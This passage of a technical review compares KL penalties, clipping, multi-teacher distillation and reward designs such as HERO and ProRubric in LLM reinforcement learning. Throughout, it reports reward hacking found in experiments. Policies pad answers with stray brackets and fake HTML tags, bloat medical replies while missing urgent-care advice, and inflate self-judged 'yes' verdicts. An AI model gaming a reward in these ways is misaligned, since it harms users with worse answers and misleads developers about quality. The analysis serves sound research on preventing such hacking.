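The order of the stages does not show what the KL coefficient is. A coefficient of zero in the maths and programming stages would only follow common RLVR practice. Nemotron-Cascade would be evidence against the penalty's usefulness with learned rewards only if the RLHF stage also used a coefficient of zero and had an independent measure of quality.

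### Clipping and masking keep training stable

Olmo 3 and GLM-5 both limit the influence of tokens whose probabilities have shifted since the model wrote them. Olmo 3 clips the ratio of new to old probability and applies a capped correction for differences between its generation and training software. GLM-5 is stricter in its agent training, where the model may be updated several times during one long response. It gives zero weight to any token whose ratio falls outside a band around 1, and it discards responses that began under too old a version of the model.

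If a token belongs to a good response but has become much less likely, ordinary clipping still lets the update raise its probability. GLM-5's mask excludes that token from the update because the sample no longer represents what the current policy would write.

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) measured the effect of clipping in a small experiment, training a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model on school maths problems with partly stale samples. Without clipping, accuracy was 4 to 6 points lower than with fresh samples. GRPO's clipping and GSPO each restored all of the lost accuracy. The reward was an answer check, so the drop came from stale data and not from the model exploiting the reward.

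None of these methods distinguishes a good change from a bad one. If a policy becomes slightly more flattering with each batch, the change stays inside every band, just as a real improvement would. IcePop is even further from a KL penalty, since its ratio can be exactly 1 for a policy that has moved far from its starting point. Clipping, masking and K2's log-ratio term may slow an exploit and give developers more time to notice it and stop the run, but they don't lower the reward it earns.

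Training can also remain stable when the reward contains many errors, provided the errors are random. Hou considers a verifier that randomly reverses some of its verdicts. If each verdict has a 30% chance of being reversed, a correct answer earns 0.7 on average and a wrong one 0.3. Correct answers still earn more, and although the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.4, standardization largely restores the scale. In contrast, a judge that always prefers confident answers pushes the policy in the same direction in every batch.

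Ai2 trained the Olmo 3 base model on random rewards, with no KL penalty, to check for leaked test questions. Benchmark scores stayed flat or declined. Without the penalty, nothing guaranteed that the model would keep its existing abilities.

### What can limit an exploit

Reference answers make the reward itself harder to exploit. A judge given the answer "44 euros" can reject a persuasive explanation that arrives at 40, which it might otherwise score highly. Most of Olmo 3's judged prompts probably come with a reference answer. References work best for facts and calculations. When a prompt asks for advice, the reference is only one of many good responses, and a policy could match its content while exaggerating features that the judge rewards.

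K2 sets a maximum number of tokens for each type of task and penalizes responses that exceed it. This blocks a common exploit, in which responses grow ever longer because a critic scores detailed answers higher. K2 also has a separate check for responses that falsely claim to have followed an instruction.

Judges tend to prefer longer responses, so before reinforcement learning began, Ai2 filtered the Instruct models' chat and multi-turn preference data to keep only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 100 tokens. The resulting model had lower maths scores at first but improved more steadily during reinforcement learning, while a higher-scoring model without length control showed signs of instability or decline sooner. Shorter answers also fit better within the 7B model's 8,000-token limit, so the benefit may have had little to do with the judge.

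Auxiliary losses hold on to good behaviour directly. K2 adds what Moonshot calls a PTX loss, which is ordinary supervised training on hand-selected examples, carried out alongside reinforcement learning:

$$L_{\text{PTX}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x)\right],$$

where $D$ is the curated data. Apart from a constant, this equals the KL divergence from the distribution of the curated responses to the policy. It is the forward direction, which mainly penalizes the policy for losing responses that the data contains.

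At equal weight, an auxiliary PTX loss penalises a new habit less than a KL penalty does. Suppose an exploit grows from one response in a thousand to half of all responses, and every other response loses probability in proportion. The PTX loss rises by about 0.69 for each curated response, while the usual reverse KL from the starting policy would be 2.76. But the PTX loss adds information that a KL penalty lacks, because someone has selected its examples for quality. If they include plain, honest answers to requests for advice, the loss favours such answers over flattery, even if the starting model often flattered. With only mathematics and code, it mostly prevents forgetting.

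Checkpoint selection can substitute for a KL penalty when the tests detect the problem. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments, stopping earlier gave the same true quality as a KL penalty at the same divergence. For Olmo 3 Instruct, Ai2 started reinforcement learning from two DPO models and chose the final checkpoint by its average score, the length of its responses and a "vibe test", in which people try the model and look for bad behaviour. The selected 32B checkpoint had still lost 10 points on AlpacaEval. An average over many benchmarks can hide a decline in one, and the chosen checkpoint is a compromise between domains that may peak at different times.

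### KL as distance to several teachers

GLM-5 drops the KL penalty from reasoning and then, at the end of training, makes a KL divergence the whole objective. Training in stages had eroded earlier skills, so Zhipu uses the final model from each earlier stage as a teacher. The current model, the student, writes a response to a prompt from one teacher's training set. Each token then receives the advantage

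$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t)}{\pi(y_t)},$$

with both probabilities conditioned on the text so far. A token that the teacher gives 60% and the student 30% has an advantage of 0.69. One that the teacher gives 1% and the student 20% has an advantage of −3.0. The average over the student's own samples is minus the KL divergence from the teacher, so raising it brings the two models together. Zhipu needs only one response per prompt, because the comparison with the teacher replaces the comparison within a group.

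Xiaomi built its post-training around this idea. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) calls the method multi-teacher on-policy distillation. Xiaomi first fine-tunes a general model, then trains specialists, each with rewards suited to its domain. In the last stage, a student model writes responses and learns from the relevant specialist at every token. *MOPD* (2026), a paper on the method, reports that the finished 309-billion-parameter model matched or exceeded its specialist teachers on most benchmarks.

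This arrangement limits the spread of a learned reward's side effects. A reward model might teach the writing specialist to open with long preambles, but the maths specialist never trains on that reward and doesn't pick up the habit. On maths prompts, the student moves toward the maths specialist. GLM-5's last stage can undo existing side effects in the same way, because the reasoning model it uses as a teacher comes from before general training.

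On writing prompts, however, the student also learns the preambles. How closely it copies them depends on how the recipe combines teachers. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) assigns each prompt to exactly one of twelve specialists and trains the student only to minimize its distance to that specialist. If the specialist uses an exploit in half its responses, the ideal student does too. DeepSeek-V4 instead minimizes a weighted sum of the distances to its teachers, and the policy that minimizes this sum is the teachers' weighted geometric mean. If one teacher uses the exploit half the time, another uses it once in a thousand responses, and both have equal weight, the ideal student uses it in only 3% of responses. The same averaging would dilute a valuable skill that only one teacher had.

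The direction of the KL divergence also matters. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* uses the reverse KL, as GLM-5 does. *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes four teachers and a forward KL, which is computed over each teacher's 32 most likely tokens and groups the remaining probability together. The reverse KL is larger when the student has a bad habit that the teacher lacks, so it penalizes that habit more strongly. If the student fails to copy one of the teacher's habits, the forward KL is larger and penalizes the student more.

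Teachers also have to be close enough to the student. *MOPD* compares two maths teachers for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 student, one from the student's own lineage and the other a stronger Qwen3 model with a different distribution. Training was smooth with the related teacher and increasingly unstable with the stronger one. With the stronger teacher, the version of the loss that uses only the most likely tokens collapsed around step 18, and two of its five benchmark scores fell below 1, compared with about 52 and 65 for the related teacher. A specialist that drifted very far during its own reinforcement learning might cause similar instability, which would be a reason to keep a KL penalty in specialist training even if the rewards were reliable.

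Some recipes add a reward to distillation. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), MiMo-V2-Flash's training can combine the teachers' token-level signals with advantages from outcome rewards. Its successor, MiMo-V2.5, has the same option and can also use a frozen copy of the student as one of the teachers. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) says this copy anchors the student on prompts where the other teachers would push it toward unfamiliar behavior.

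On those prompts, the combined advantage is

$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{frozen}}(y_t)}{\pi(y_t)} + \alpha A_{\text{outcome}},$$

where α sets the weight of the outcome reward. Dividing by α leaves the outcome advantage minus $1/\alpha$ times the log-ratio of the student to its frozen copy. This is a KL penalty toward a fixed reference policy with β = 1/α, so a weight of 10 on the outcome reward corresponds to a KL coefficient of 0.1.

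## Experiments that vary the penalty or the reward mix

Olmo 3 trained successfully with a judge and no penalty, but Ai2 published no matching run with a penalty. Smaller experiments provide such comparisons. One tests combinations of the KL coefficient β and the type of reward, and another tests four values of β while a judge supplies the reward. Others keep β fixed and change how the learned score enters the reward.

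### The same penalty under a rule and under a judge

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K's school word problems. In some runs a rule checked the final answer. In others a judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, read the problem, the true answer and the response, and graded correctness from 1 to 5. Either way, correctness earned up to 2 points and formatting up to 3. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved after training:

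| Training | Rule, 0.5B model | Rule, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| β = 0 | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| β = 0.05 | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularization, β = 0 | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

With the rule, the penalty lowered the smaller model's result by 8 points and barely changed the larger one's. With the judge and no penalty, the larger model ended far below its starting point. In the judge runs without a penalty, the judge's score rose sharply while true accuracy peaked early, and the responses filled with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The judge had the correct answer in its prompt, so a reference answer does not by itself prevent this kind of hacking.

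This is the most direct test of the claim that dropping the penalty is riskier with a learned reward. The result supports the claim, but mostly because of one run that collapsed. Only the smaller model had three seeds per setting, and for that model the penalty's 3.5-point advantage under the judge is within the noise. The scores also come from the end of training, so stopping the unpenalized runs at their peak would have narrowed the difference.

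The penalty was also strong by production standards. A correct answer earned 2 points, and this version of GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so one unit of divergence carried a penalty equal to 2.5% of the reward gap between right and wrong answers. That is five times the figure for Tülu 3's 8B model and about 50 times R1's figure on a maths prompt with half the responses correct. Ackermann and colleagues did not tune β for these runs. A weaker penalty might have avoided the small model's loss under the rule, or failed to rescue the larger model under the judge.

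### Gradient regularization

The last row of the table replaces the KL penalty with a term that does not refer to the starting model at all. If $J$ is the average reward, the trainer maximizes

$$J - \gamma\, \lVert \nabla J \rVert^2,$$

where the gradient is taken with respect to the model's weights and γ sets the strength of the term. The idea is that an exploit often sits on a sharp peak. A few stray brackets change the judge's score a great deal, although they hardly change the quality of the answer. Suppose two peaks are equally high and one is ten times as sharply curved. At the same small distance from the top, the squared gradient is 100 times as large on the sharp peak, so a policy that training keeps jostling loses more there and tends to settle on the flat one.

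The trainer estimates the extra term by computing the gradient, moving the weights a tiny step along it, and computing the gradient again on the same responses. In one of the maths setups, this lengthened an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds. The method doesn't need a reference model in memory.

The gradient norm rose when the model began to hack the judge, as the theory predicts. However, the proof assumes continuous actions and a true reward that changes smoothly, while language models choose discrete tokens. Ackermann and colleagues point out that a reward can also have a flat peak in the wrong place, which their method might favour. A reward model that gives every confident answer a similarly high score could be an example.

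### Reward models, early stopping and moving references

They also compared the methods on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions for RLHF experiments, with a trained reward model as the only reward. GPT-4.1-Nano labelled the preference data and later compared the trained policies' responses with reference responses. These are the percentages of comparisons that each policy won:

| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
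|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 |
| β = 0 | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| Best β, fixed reference | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| Best β, moving reference | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 |
| Gradient regularization, β = 0 | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

All the runs used early stopping based on win rate, but the penalty still helped at every model size, unlike in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments. Some of the gain may come from selection, since the penalized runs had an extra setting to tune. But for the 3B model, the search covered only two values for the fixed-reference penalty, 0.05 and 0.1, and the gain was 8.6 points.

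In one set of summarization experiments, the policy learned from a small reward model, and a larger one stood in for true quality. A Pythia model with 1 billion parameters won 62.2% of comparisons with a tuned β and a fixed reference, and 78.1% when the trainer periodically replaced the reference with the current policy. This result goes against the expectation that a moving reference is riskier with a learned reward.

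The size of β may be part of the explanation. The searches for the Pythia models covered 0.03 to 0.1 with a fixed reference and 0.2 to 0.4 with a moving one, so the penalty within each interval was much stronger. Ackermann and colleagues also let each interval continue after the reward had levelled off, and found that the reward model became more accurate on the policy's responses during that time. Lowering β on a schedule that leads to the same theoretical optimum helped less. These results don't justify R1's combination of a moving reference with a coefficient of 0.001, which is hundreds of times smaller than the moving-reference values tested here.

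### Four penalties against a rubric

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests the KL penalty on medical questions whose answers no program can check. The policies are based on Qwen3-4B, and a judge model marks each response against a checklist of typically 20 to 30 criteria. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Training lasts 300 steps, with three seeds for each setting.

The paper reports two measures from HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, both scored by a different judge from the one used in training. Coverage uses detailed criteria like those the policy trained on. Appropriateness uses physician-written criteria held out of training, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly. In a calibration test, the scoring judge agreed with physicians' labels nearly as well as physicians agreed with each other.

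Without a penalty, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Responses became almost four times as long. In reply to "My baby has a fever", one trained policy wrote more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria. Two judges who saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers in 66% and 94% of the pairs they decided.

The weighted sum helps explain the failure. Suppose a rubric gives one point each for telling the parent to seek urgent care, mentioning fluids and mentioning a thermometer. A response that leaves out urgent care still earns two thirds of the reward, and the two easy points require no medical judgement. The paper's remedy, ProRubric, combines related criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the response meets all of its criteria. Each group also has a condition that cancels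 its credit, such as delaying urgent care.

The β sweep covers both reward designs:

| β | Sum: coverage | Sum: appropriateness | ProRubric: coverage | ProRubric: appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.1 | 26.0 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| 0.005 | 28.8 | 25.8 | 30.2 | 36.9 |
| 0.01 | 27.7 | 27.9 | 30.5 | 48.0 |
| 0.04 | 28.4 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 53.6 |
| Untrained model | 26.6 | 54.1 | 26.6 | 54.1 |

The hacking persisted despite an active penalty. With the ordinary sum, a β of 0.005 or 0.01 removed most of the gain in coverage but almost none of the harm. R1, which used the same family of algorithm, probably had a smaller β of 0.001, so this is direct evidence against relying on a penalty of the size used in production to limit the harm from a flawed rubric.

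At β = 0.04, appropriateness recovered, but the paper attributes this to the policy having almost stopped learning. Its responses averaged 4,100 characters, close to the untrained model's 3,000. The result can be read slightly more favorably, as showing that a strong penalty was a poor way to improve the model but much safer than a weak one. That run kept about a third of the coverage gain with about a sixth of the loss in appropriateness, and it matched the coverage of the runs with weaker penalties while scoring more than 20 points higher on appropriateness.

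The change was also abrupt, and it came at different values of β for the two rewards. Appropriateness jumped between 0.01 and 0.04 with the sum and between 0.005 and 0.01 with ProRubric. A β tuned on one rubric could therefore work poorly with another. The penalty worked better with ProRubric, which left less to exploit. ProRubric at 0.01 may be the most useful compromise in the table, since it gained 3.9 points of coverage and lost 6.1 in appropriateness.

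Changing the reward alone also helped. Keeping the original wording but requiring grouped criteria to be met together raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.9, and having the judge give the whole checklist a single score raised it to 36.7. Halving the maximum response length raised it only to 27.1. Without a penalty, no version reached the untrained model's 54.1. On a separate test of appropriateness in four domains, training on the summed reward without a penalty lowered the score most in medicine, by 28.9 points. It lowered the score by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing.

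*Rubric Dropout* (2026) keeps the sum but hides a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each update. All responses in a group are scored on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them directly. The paper evaluated models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters every 20 steps, using both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. The training judge's score kept rising after the stronger judge's score had peaked. Dropout reduced the later decline in the stronger judge's score but did not raise its peak. A developer with access to the stronger judge could have done as well without dropout by stopping training at the peak, which is closer to what Gao, Schulman and Hilton found.

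In *EXPO*, Lin, Gong and colleagues (2026) instead change β during the run. They train on maths with verifiable rewards only, and argue that a fixed penalty holds the model back most when it is failing and needs to explore. They therefore make β rise and fall with each batch's accuracy. With this rule and a schedule that favours problems of medium difficulty, an 8B model solved 76.7% of AIME 2025 problems within 32 attempts, compared with 63.3% for GRPO, a difference of four problems. If a judge's average score replaced accuracy, the same rule would tighten the penalty as the score rose, which might slow exploitation of the judge but would also slow real improvement.

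### HERO: ranking within the verifier's verdicts

A verifier can limit a reward model more directly than a KL penalty does. HERO, the method that Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, propose for maths, sorts the responses to each problem by the verifier's verdict and lets a reward model rank them only within each set. With the same range for both sets, as in their main runs, the reward is

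$$\hat{r} = v - \delta + 2\delta\, \frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}},$$

where $v$ is 1 if the verifier accepts the response and 0 if it does not, $s$ is the reward model's score, and $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest scores among responses with the same verdict. The paper writes α and β for the ranges, which are unrelated to the KL coefficient. They are 0.05 for problems that are easy to verify and 0.1 for harder or mixed sets.

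Suppose two correct responses score 6 and 2, and two wrong ones score 9 and −1. With δ = 0.05:

| Response | Reward model's score | Score plus verifier's 0 or 1 | HERO reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6 | 7 | 1.05 |
| Correct | 2 | 3 | 0.95 |
| Wrong | 9 | 9 | 0.05 |
| Wrong | −1 | −1 | −0.05 |

Simple addition gives a wrong response the highest reward of the four. Under HERO, that response's reward stays 0.9 below that of the worse correct one, even if its reward-model score rises from 9 to 900. A wrong answer can gain at most 0.1, however high a reward-model score the policy learns to get. Qwen2.5-Math's formula also ranks every correct response above every wrong one, but the two reward ranges meet at zero, so a correct answer with a low reward-model score can earn only slightly more than a wrong one with a high score.

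The limit weakens when all the responses to a problem have the same verdict. If all eight are wrong, their rewards range from −0.05 to 0.05, and GRPO's standardization scales these up to full-size advantages that depend only on the reward model. Tao and colleagues intend this effect, but it also lets the policy learn to raise its reward-model score on problems it never solves. If at least one of the eight is correct, every wrong response gets a negative advantage at δ = 0.05.

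The HERO experiments used a KL coefficient of β = 0 for Qwen3-4B-Base and β = 0.001 for OctoThinker-8B, a model derived from Llama. The two runs also differ in group size and response length, so the penalty's effect can't be isolated by comparing them. When trained on easily verified problems, the Qwen model averaged 62.0 on four maths tests with HERO's combined reward, 58.3 with the verifier alone and 56.4 with the reward model alone. On two tests whose answers are hard for a program to check, its averages were 66.3, 57.1 and 54.6, based on GPT-4o's comparison of its answers with known ones. HERO also led for the 8B model, by smaller margins.

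Simple weighted sums of the two rewards scored 55.9 to 58.7 on the four easier tests, no real improvement over the verifier alone. Tülu 3's experiment with adding reward model scores to the verifiable reward had also suggested that this doesn't help. HERO's result suggests that the problem in Tülu 3 may have been how the two were combined, though HERO's reward model specialized in mathematics and Tülu 3's did not.

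Much of HERO's benefit came from ranking the responses that the verifier had rejected, some of which are correct. On a set of hard-to-verify problems, the best rule-based verifier accepted only 68% of correct answers, though it accepted no wrong ones. The reward model, at a low threshold, accepted 92% of correct answers but also 46% of wrong ones. Ranking the rejected responses with the reward model gives more reward to some of the correct answers the verifier missed, without letting wrong answers outscore verified ones.

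Those errors caused accuracy to collapse in a run that used only the reward model, without the verifier, on hard-to-verify problems. The average reward rose from below 5 to above 40 in 150 steps, while accuracy on MATH500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to under 20% at step 100 and almost zero at step 150. With the same reward model on easily verified problems, training progressed steadily. If these runs used the main settings for Qwen3-4B-Base, they had no KL penalty. The main results include a MATH500 score of 79.6 for reward-model training on hard-to-verify problems, which must come from an earlier checkpoint or a different run.

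### Judges that only check an answer

*Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used model-based verifiers for school maths and college exam questions, whose reference answers are often too long or loosely worded for a rule to check. Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 30,000 questions from each source, with a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.01 in every run to reduce the effect of bias in the reward model. The rewards were standardized before the penalty was subtracted, so when half the answers in a batch are correct, the penalty is as strong relative to the reward as in Tülu 3. Maths accuracy reached 62.7% with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model as the verifier, compared with 57.2% with a rule that gave yes-or-no verdicts.

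This shows that a policy can learn from such a verifier under a moderate penalty, but Su and colleagues ran nothing at β = 0, so it doesn't show whether the penalty prevented hacking. They also measured accuracy with the same 72B model. Its judgments agreed closely with GPT-4o's in a separate check, but a policy that had learned to exploit the verifier's errors in training might have exploited them again in the test.

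*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by training on judges' checklist scores and testing with IFEval's rules. The starting 7B model scored 73.9. After 500 steps, it scored 84.2 with a 20B outside judge and 85.0 with a 120B one, compared with 88.9 for a model trained on the rules themselves. The 20B judge had accepted about a third of failing responses when it graded whole answers, and about 28% of failed items when it graded with a checklist. Judges can therefore make many mistakes and still teach the right behaviour, provided the policy does not find a pattern in those mistakes.

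When the policy served as its own judge while it continued to train, its IFEval score fell to 55.1 by step 400. The model could raise its reward by answering "yes" more often as a judge. Using a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge avoided this drop but brought no improvement. Dash and colleagues reached 77.0 in 100 steps by also training the judge on labelled examples and penalizing "yes" verdicts on responses that had failed overall. A KL penalty computed only on answers to users would not directly measure whether the judge was becoming more lenient.

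### From small runs to large mixed ones

The experiments are small beside production training:

| Study | Policy size | Learned reward | β | Training length | Separate measure of quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ackermann and colleagues, GSM8K | 0.5B and 1.5B | 1.5B judge | 0 and 0.05 | 84 minutes for one 0.5B run | Known answers |
| Ackermann and colleagues, AlpacaFarm | 0.5B to 3B | Reward model | 0, and 0.03 to 0.15 | 500 to 1,000 steps | GPT-4.1-Nano |
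| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, β sweep | 4B | Rubric judge | 0 to 0.04 | 300 steps | Physicians' criteria |
| Tao and colleagues | 4B and 8B | Reward model within verdicts | 0 or 0.001 | 20 passes over 2,000 problems | Known answers |
| Su and colleagues | 7B | Answer-checking models | 0.01 | 30,000 questions per source | None separate from the 72B judge |

HERO's limit on the reward for wrong answers should carry over to large runs, because it follows from the formula, not the model's size. But it needs a verifier for the prompt, so it cannot apply to requests for advice. The danger of summing rubric points probably carries over too. Without a penalty, an 8B policy's appropriateness score fell from 62.5 to 29.5, a larger drop than the 4B policy's, and easy points raise a stronger policy's reward just as much.

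The collapse on GSM8K is weaker evidence about production pipelines. The judge in that experiment was no larger than the bigger policy, whereas Olmo 3 used a 32B judge and DeepSeek-V3.2 trained with learned rewards for thousands of steps. Better judges may make reward hacking slower or rarer. But several of these failures appeared within 150 steps, and a long production run gives a policy far more time to find an exploit.

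The β values in these experiments are not a guide for other pipelines, because they depend on the reward and the estimator. Both studies that compared β = 0 with a positive value put the penalty in the loss and used GRPO's usual estimator. A corrected estimator might have contained the rubric hacking at a lower β, or with less loss of learning.

None of these studies trained a single policy on both verifiable maths and judged open-ended prompts. Most scored every response in a run with the same combination of rewards, and the rubric study trained a separate policy for each domain. They therefore don't test Seed1.5-VL's use of one β for judged prompts and another for verified ones, or measure how far habits learned from a judge spread into maths answers.
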